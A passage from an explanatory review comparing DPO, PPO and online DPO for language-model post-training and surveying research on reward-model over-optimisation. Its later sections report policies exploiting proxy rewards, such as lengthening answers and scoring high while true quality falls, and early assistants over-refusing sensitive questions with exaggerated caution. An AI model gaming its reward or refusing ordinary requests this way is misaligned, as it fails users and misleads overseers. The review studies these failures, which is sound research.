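The middle term rewards the policy for separating the pair, and the squared term holds it near the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, compares the squared term to a KL penalty, but Tang and colleagues show that the two generally differ. The KL penalty depends on the responses the policy generates, whereas the squared term depends only on those in the dataset. If training makes both responses in a pair ten times less likely, ρ and the loss stay the same,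 even though the lost probability has gone to responses outside the dataset.

The choice between the three losses seems to matter less than how developers tune them. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found similar performance across the variants after tuning β for each. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, found larger differences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. DPO had a win rate of 28.9%, IPO 26.9% and SLiC 22.9%, compared with 19.2% before training. The gap between DPO and IPO is small given 90% confidence intervals of about ±1.6 points.

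### The 2023 claim that DPO dominates PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's trade-off between reward and KL divergence "strictly dominates" PPO's. In their experiment, GPT-2-large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

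That last result is more informative about how well PPO was trained than about its objective. For a known reward, the exact solutions at different values of β give the highest possible reward at each KL divergence. If PPO did worse than DPO while using the true reward, it had not come close to its optimum.

DPO's lead was smaller in the team's larger experiments. On TL;DR summaries from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On summaries of news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference and PPO won 26%. For dialogue, the only PPO model the team tried was a public one that never beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling and found that DPO was similar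 or better. In Ahmadian and colleagues' later experiments with Pythia on TL;DR, PPO led DPO by one point.

### Responses that nobody rated

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) answered the 2023 claim with a theorem and a better-tuned PPO. According to the theorem, every policy that is optimal for a reward model fitted to the preference data also minimises the DPO loss, but so do some other policies.

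The first part follows from the derivation of DPO. The implicit reward of an optimal policy equals the reward model's score up to a constant, so the two have the same loss on the data. So if PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy. For the second part, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which A beat B.

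| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Since the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, the DPO loss is log(1 + [π(B)/π(A)]^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever B has zero probability and A has nonzero probability. The policy in the bottom row achieves this while giving 0.9 of its probability to a response that nobody rated. PPO's objective excludes that policy because the KL divergence is infinite if a policy can produce a response that the reference policy cannot.

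A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. If the reference probabilities were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the policy in the bottom row would have a KL divergence of 3.3 nats. PPO might still move to that policy if the reward model overrated C enough, which could happen because no comparison has tested the reward model on C either.

The theorem also describes which policies minimise the loss, but training may not reach the bad ones. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would raise A's logit, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, and C's probability would fall. In a neural network the responses share weights, so updates to A and B can also make C more likely. Xu and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to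 0.23. Their reward model also scored some unrated responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

On real data, DPO performed worse when the starting policy differed from the source of the preference pairs. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on preferences from SafeRLHF. They chose the more helpful response as the winner if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, the policy is trained with DPO on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. In the table, helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model released with the SafeRLHF dataset.

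| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe SafeRLHF responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe SafeRLHF responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

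Fine-tuning the starting policy on matching data raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points without any change to the algorithm. PPO became safe from either starting policy because its reward model scored the policy's own outputs. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe made DPO safer but much less helpful, since only those pairs rewarded helpfulness. Iterative DPO, which adds new data, matched PPO on safety but remained far less helpful.

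The methods were closer on HH, the dialogue dataset. GPT-4 judged PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

### Code, and how much tuning decides

Xu and colleagues also trained Code Llama models to solve programming problems, using a verifiable reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems from the APPS benchmark that each model solved in at least one of five attempts.

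| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

PPO slightly hurt the smallest model and helped the largest by 5.8 points. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning needs a starting policy that already succeeds fairly often. Iterative DPO reduced the score at every size, although the tests gave it nearly perfect labels. This is possibly because the team used a solution from the dataset as the winner when the policy failed to solve a problem, so DPO trained on code the policy would rarely have written.

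On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and produced many meaningless code fragments.

PPO's lead on code came only after careful tuning. With a 34B model and a batch size of 64, standard PPO scored 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT score. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, and a larger batch raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference policy slowly follow the current one, which loosens the KL penalty, raised it to 44.4%.

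On HH dialogue, which used a learned reward, the same three changes raised PPO's score on a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718. Even untuned PPO beat iterative DPO, which scored 0.678, whereas on APPS untuned PPO would have lost badly. Xu and colleagues mainly varied DPO's data and paid less attention to its settings than to PPO's, so their comparison may favour PPO.

### PPO and DPO on identical data

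*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a wider range of skills. The experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

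| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO's gain is most consistent in coding, where it led on all five datasets. Most of the average gain in reasoning comes from Nectar, and all of the gain in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic answers. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their lead. Scores for factual knowledge and instruction following hardly differed.

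Across all the skills tested, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. When the comparison was repeated with Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. The choice of data mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on 14 datasets, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO can also use resources that offline DPO cannot. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the Llama 3 score rose to 65.8. Adding prompts without labelled responses can help too. After PPO training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on prompts from GSM8K's training set, Tülu 2's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. The comparison between PPO and DPO was equal in labelled data but not in computation, since PPO had to train a reward model and a critic and generate new responses throughout training.

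### Iterative and online DPO

PPO and offline DPO differ in both their loss and their data, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the DPO loss and varied the age of the data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A copy of the policy writes several responses to each prompt.
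2. A reward model or an automatic check scores them.
3. A high-scoring response and a low-scoring one form a pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and after s weight updates the copy takes on the policy's current weights.

Online DPO refreshes the copy after every update (s = 1), so it always trains on responses from the current policy. Offline DPO never refreshes the copy. Iterative DPO usually goes through the whole dataset before each refresh, and the "semi-online" runs in this study refreshed more often than that. The reference policy can stay fixed or be refreshed along with the copy.

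The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 real user prompts with a learned reward, and separately on mathematics with a verifiable reward. For the models trained with the learned reward, GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and on Arena-Hard. The table's last column gives Math500 accuracy for the models trained on mathematics.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) | Math500 (verifiable) |
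|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO trailed GRPO on all five measures. Online DPO beat GRPO on four of them, slightly on some and clearly on others. On the fifth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it made up 12.2 of the 16.1 points between offline DPO and GRPO, or about three quarters. Since offline and online DPO used the same loss and the same source of labels, the improvement came from training on newer responses.

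The responses could come from an older copy of the model. On mathematics, refreshing that copy every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as refreshing it after every update. Refreshing less often lets the generating machines work through many prompts in parallel while training continues. With the learned reward, a gap of 100 updates made training unstable, but 32 updates already covered the whole set of prompts.

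Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, which the team reduced by raising a constant in Adam that limits its step size when gradients are tiny. With the learned reward, answers also grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the team corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. Online DPO on the learned reward alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of reward gave 57.3% and kept the AlpacaEval score at 65.6% with GPT-4o as judge.

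Differences in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which iterative DPO failed on code. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any mathematics problem whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so both responses in each pair came from a recent version of the policy. They also started from a newer model that had already been through extensive instruction training. They tested only this model, so the result may not hold for a weak starting policy.

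### When are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the policy and reward networks can represent their targets. Reaching that policy with either method also requires enough comparisons to cover everything the reference policy might write, and training that runs to the optimum. Zeng and colleagues note that the exact solution behind DPO assumes optimisation over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them.

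Yang and colleagues also propose that the optimal policy must make the winner of every pair more likely than the loser. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the loser. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, the winner's true reward is one point higher, and β = 0.2. The exact solution multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by e^(1/0.2) ≈ 148, so the loser remains about 6.7 times as likely.

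Yang and colleagues overstate the difference between DPO and RLHF when they conclude that the two are equivalent only if no such pair exists. The formula that connects rewards to probability ratios holds whichever response is more likely. With enough data, DPO would therefore reach the same policy as RLHF, and both would still favour the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a similar result for IPO. At τ = 0.1, a policy can have zero IPO loss on this pair and still rank it wrongly. The example shows the risk of using a weak reference policy, in RLHF as much as in DPO.

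To correct such pairs, Yang and colleagues add a margin to the DPO loss that requires a larger separation between the two responses, especially where the reference policy gives a response low probability. This raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% with DPO to 32.6%. The margin is a deliberate departure from the standard RLHF objective.

DPO and RLHF can perform differently even with unlimited data, because the reward model and the policy may be limited in what they can represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove which method can do better depending on these limits, measuring performance by true reward minus the KL penalty.

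| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | either may be better |

If only the policy is limited, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then find the best policy that the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose probability ratios best fit the comparisons, which may be a different one. Online DPO does not always match RLHF here. If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises a distorted reward, which DPO avoids. When both networks are limited in the same way, offline DPO and RLHF again perform equally well, and online DPO can beat them both.

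Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity for its task. A reward model only has to judge finished responses, while DPO's policy has to account, at every token, for the reward of every possible continuation and its probability under the reference policy. In experiments with GPT-2-large, a small, old model, RLHF beat online DPO when the team froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO won when they instead froze most of the reward model.

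The harder target may also require more data. Shi and colleagues analyse two-token responses in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall in proportion to (k log d)/n, but DPO's falls only in proportion to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The reward model achieves its rate with a computationally demanding estimator that searches for the few relevant features. For an estimator that needs less computation, the proven bound is too loose to show an advantage at the large sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies. In the GPT-2-large experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

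Shi and colleagues use their theory to explain the earlier conflicting results, attributing DPO's win in 2023 to a weak reward model and PPO's wins in 2024 to good rewards combined with limited policies. The first explanation is incomplete, because PPO also lost in 2023 when it used the true reward. The second fits poorly with Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics results, where the reward was a reliable check and online DPO still matched GRPO. In that experiment, the coverage assumption probably failed for offline DPO. Its pairs came from the original policy, so they became less representative of the policy's outputs as training changed it.

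## How does true quality change as the policy drifts?

Offline DPO performs worse when the policy moves away from the responses in its preference pairs, and a reward model can become less reliable for the same reason. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that as the policy drifts, true quality rises quickly, levels off and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found the same pattern in newer models, although they, like the 2022 study, used a large model in place of human judges.

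### Early signs

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw reward and quality diverge at Anthropic. They used PPO to train assistants of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons. To check for over-optimisation without collecting new labels, they split the comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised the policy against one model and used the other only for grading. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but in every run the policy eventually scored lower on the grading model than on the model it was trained against. Larger reward models were more robust to this than small ones.

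Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this test can miss errors, because two models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. If both overrate long answers, for example, no gap appears between their scores. The team also ran two stricter checks. In one, they trained policies against small reward models and graded the policies with a 52-billion-parameter one, and the policies eventually did poorly. In the other, crowdworkers compared snapshots from different points in training and found large improvements, though smaller ones than the reward model's scores predicted.

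Over-optimisation was also visible in the policies' responses. Many early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A refusal is usually enough for a high harmlessness score, so PPO quickly pushed that score to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still well inside their range.

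When Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence, they got roughly straight lines. They explain this by treating training as a small change to the starting policy. Reward grows in proportion to a small change, but KL divergence grows in proportion to its square. The exact solution for the penalised objective shows where the slope comes from. Write t for 1/β, so that the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)), and let s be the standard deviation of the reward over the reference policy's responses. For small t,

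gain in expected reward ≈ t · s²

KL ≈ t² · s² / 2

and eliminating t gives

gain ≈ s · √(2 · KL)

In the three-response example from the first section, s is 0.67 and the solution for β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.30 nats. The formula predicts a gain of 0.52, and the actual gain is 0.56. Both figures are gains in proxy reward, so tracking true quality requires a second measurement at every distance.

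### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. In each pair, it always labelled the response it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of their 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They shifted all scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

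They then optimised against each proxy using PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n, which samples n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it still defines a new policy because high-scoring responses become more likely to reach the user. Raising n increases the optimisation against the proxy.

The standard formula for how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy is

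KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n samples has the largest of n such values, whose density is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

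E[log(n · u^(n−1))] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n when u is the largest of n values. The formula gives about 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) proves that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. In the paper's simplest example, the policy has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

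The formula's error depends on how often the samples repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10^−9, that is 0.002 nats, so the formula works well for long answers, which almost never repeat word for word. It can be far off for questions with short answers. If the top-scoring response has a probability of 1%, the true divergence approaches log 100, or 4.6 nats, as n grows. This doesn't affect the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured at each n, but on some prompts the policy may have moved less than their KL axis indicates.

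Beirami and colleagues also prove that when the same reward is used to select and judge responses, best-of-n beats a single sample in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons. This limit is 91% at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100, so sampling more than that can hardly raise the win rate. It mainly replaces a good response with one that the proxy scores even higher, and the proxy may no longer be reliable at such high scores.

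Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n picked, using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters, for a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
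| 30,000 | a description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranked the right answer first among ten samples, but nonsense first among a hundred. The gold score then recovers, which shows how noisy a single question is. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rates the pothole above the sponge.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

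Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Since KL grows with the square of a small change, d behaves roughly like a distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a reflects how much quality each unit of distance would add if the proxy stayed equally useful, and b reflects how fast that benefit shrinks. Each method has its own a and b, which depend on the reward model's size and training data.

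The team chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from theory. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they settled on it using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula made worse predictions at large distances.

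Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b), where R = a² / (4b)

(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b · exp(a/b − 1)

The next table uses made-up coefficients, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

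| KL (nats) | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 8 | out of reach | −8.00 | 0.64 |

Here true quality under best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. Reinforcement learning reaches nearly the same peak quality but needs about four times the divergence, and quality then declines much more slowly. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at e² ≈ 7.4 times. In practice, best-of-n would need too many samples to get close to that point. PPO has no such limit, since the policy can keep drifting for as long as training continues.

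Where the peak falls in reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to b. If a slightly better reward model lowered b from 0.25 to 0.20, the peak for best-of-n would move from 4 nats to 6.25. For reinforcement learning, it would move from about 16 nats to 55, and the peak score would rise from 1.01 to 1.48. A small error in b could therefore cause a developer who fitted the curve to the early part of a run to badly misjudge where quality will start to fall.

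### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, true quality began to fall later. For a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, b declined smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every reward model, so all the benefit of a larger one came from a lower b and appeared mainly far from the starting policy.

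More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't get past the threshold with less data, and they warn that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

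Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. This comparison covers only two sizes, and both policies are very weak by today's standards. Gao and colleagues caution that their trends may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

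True quality peaked and then declined at much higher KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-n. Best-of-n always selects from the starting policy's responses, so its divergence grows only with log n. PPO starts each update from the policy the last one produced. If the updates keep pointing in similar directions, d grows in proportion to the number of steps and KL grows with the square of that number, which roughly matches the observed growth. Some of that movement may be unrelated to reward, since a policy can move away from its starting point by changing its phrasing in ways that don't affect either reward model's score.

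The same KL divergence therefore means different things for different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but PPO's gold score then peaked higher.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence, but not the gold score. The policy moved along the same gold curve as before and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked much like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues advise caution because they had seen signs that this result depends heavily on the training settings, and they left most of PPO's settings at their defaults.

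### How much drift can a set of comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026, starting from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of responses that suit a given prompt, they prove that

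gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities inside the brackets sets the limit. When that is K, the bound is σ√(2K), the same square-root law that describes small changes to a policy. Bai and colleagues guessed in 2022 that their straight lines might mark the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, which is correct in this simplified model.

When the amount of comparison data is the limit, the policy can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM candidates. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about any other response. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

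The amount of useful drift therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data. Suppose for simplicity that p = 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain stops rising at 3.9σ, when drift reaches about 7.6 nats. With a million comparisons, it stops rising at 5.4σ, when drift reaches about 14.5 nats. A thousandfold increase in labelling would raise the best possible gain by only 38%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues collected 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used best-of-n to select from the stored responses, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. For proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. The results were similar when they reweighted the responses by exp(r/β),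 which approximates the exact solution of the penalised objective. The rule also fit the results, slightly less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the square root. A line in log M fitted the same peaks almost as well, at 99.0%, and the team could not statistically distinguish the two fits for the smallest proxies. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The added prompts may therefore account for much of the growth in the peaks. The close fit down to 600 comparisons makes a threshold near 2,000, like the one from 2022, unlikely here, perhaps because these proxies began as much better language models.

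The bound plateaus once K passes log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that point, further drift does not improve quality, but the bound does not imply that quality falls. Any fall depends on how the reward model misjudges unfamiliar responses.

### Does quality still fall with newer models?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed the 2022 design closely but repeated it over several rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of its answers, and PPO optimised the policy against a newly trained proxy. The models were small even for 2025, with Pythia-410M as the policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Over-optimisation usually shrank from one round to the next, but some remained after four rounds however the team combined the data, reward models and policies.

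Gao and colleagues had worked out what their formula implies for such a process. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, each round adds (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)). The total is

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

so retraining the reward model adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29 · b · d. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, most versions likewise gained little after the third round. The agreement is only loose support for the formula. Some of their versions went back to the SFT model at the start of each round, so the distances did not add up, and their reward models improved over time, which the assumption of a constant b rules out.

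The clearest recent example of true quality falling comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with online DPO. Their reward models were generative judges, language models that read two stories and write which is better. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The team used a fixed 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and converted its verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings.

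With a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge as the reward, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this 302-point gap means that the policy at its peak would beat the later one in about 85% of comparisons. Training the judge had raised its agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. Yet at step 460, a policy trained with the original, untrained judge had a slightly higher rating of 542. The trained judge produced the higher peak, so which judge looks better depends on when policy training stops.

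Judges that gave only a verdict led to higher peak ratings than reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, though they agreed with the gold judge less often on the fixed set. At 4 billion parameters, the peak rating with a verdict-only judge was 961. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because Raychev and colleagues trained one kind of judge with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. The experiment confirms that ratings rise and then fall, but it doesn't test the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning because the team tracked ratings by training step.

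*What Broke & Why*, the practical guide cited earlier, describes a similar pattern. In its purest form, the reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but KL divergence grows without limit and scores on a held-out evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide describes a common failure rather than reporting a controlled measurement, and the reward function that the policy exploits may or may not be learned.

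*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which reward and true quality did not diverge. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. An answer key hidden from the judge determined which of the 25,600 samples in each run were actually correct. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, even as the answers changed.

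The result shows that a learned reward can stay accurate as the policy drifts, at least for a while. But the run lasted only 100 steps, about where *What Broke & Why* places the start of the typical decline. Questions with a single correct answer are also easier to judge than stories or advice, and a judge that is well calibrated on such questions is less likely to be misled by style.

### Would people see the same curve?

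Nearly all of these measurements use a gold reward model in place of human judgement, which probably makes the proxy look better than it is. The gold model and the proxy are both neural networks, often with similar architectures and training data, so they are likely to share some errors. If both overrate confident answers, the gold score will keep rising as the policy learns to sound more confident than it should. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human labels. In that case, human-judged quality could peak before the gold score does.

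The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues is linked to people only indirectly. It was trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Nobody checked whether it agrees with readers about stories from a heavily optimised policy, although the measured fall in quality depends on those stories. The team repeated part of the comparison between the two kinds of judge using a different learned judge, and the results were inconclusive.

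Human labels also have problems that a gold model leaves out. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly could train a policy to produce such answers. Gao and colleagues treat this as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their design cannot detect because it uses the gold score as the measure of true quality.

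The direct test is to save the policy at several points in training and have people compare the versions, as Bai and colleagues did. Their crowdworkers' ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions, so the gap between predicted and actual quality also appears when people are the judges. However, their models still improved considerably during training, which makes this weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a decline in ratings would be. The newer experiments by Wolf and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues all used models as judges, so they don't show at what KL divergence people would begin to prefer an earlier version.

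## Why does the learned reward fail far from the starting policy?

Optimising against a reward model can go wrong for at least three reasons. The model's scores are noisy, it is applied to responses unlike those it was trained on, and it relies on features such as length that correlate with quality only up to a point. Noise makes the proxy reward higher than the true improvement warrants, but noise alone does not explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

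### Selection on noise

If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, the highest-scoring responses will tend to be good, but their scores will also tend to be inflated by noise. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall candidates are better players on average, but by less than one would expect from their height.

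If the gold reward and the noise both follow normal distributions, the expected gains are related by

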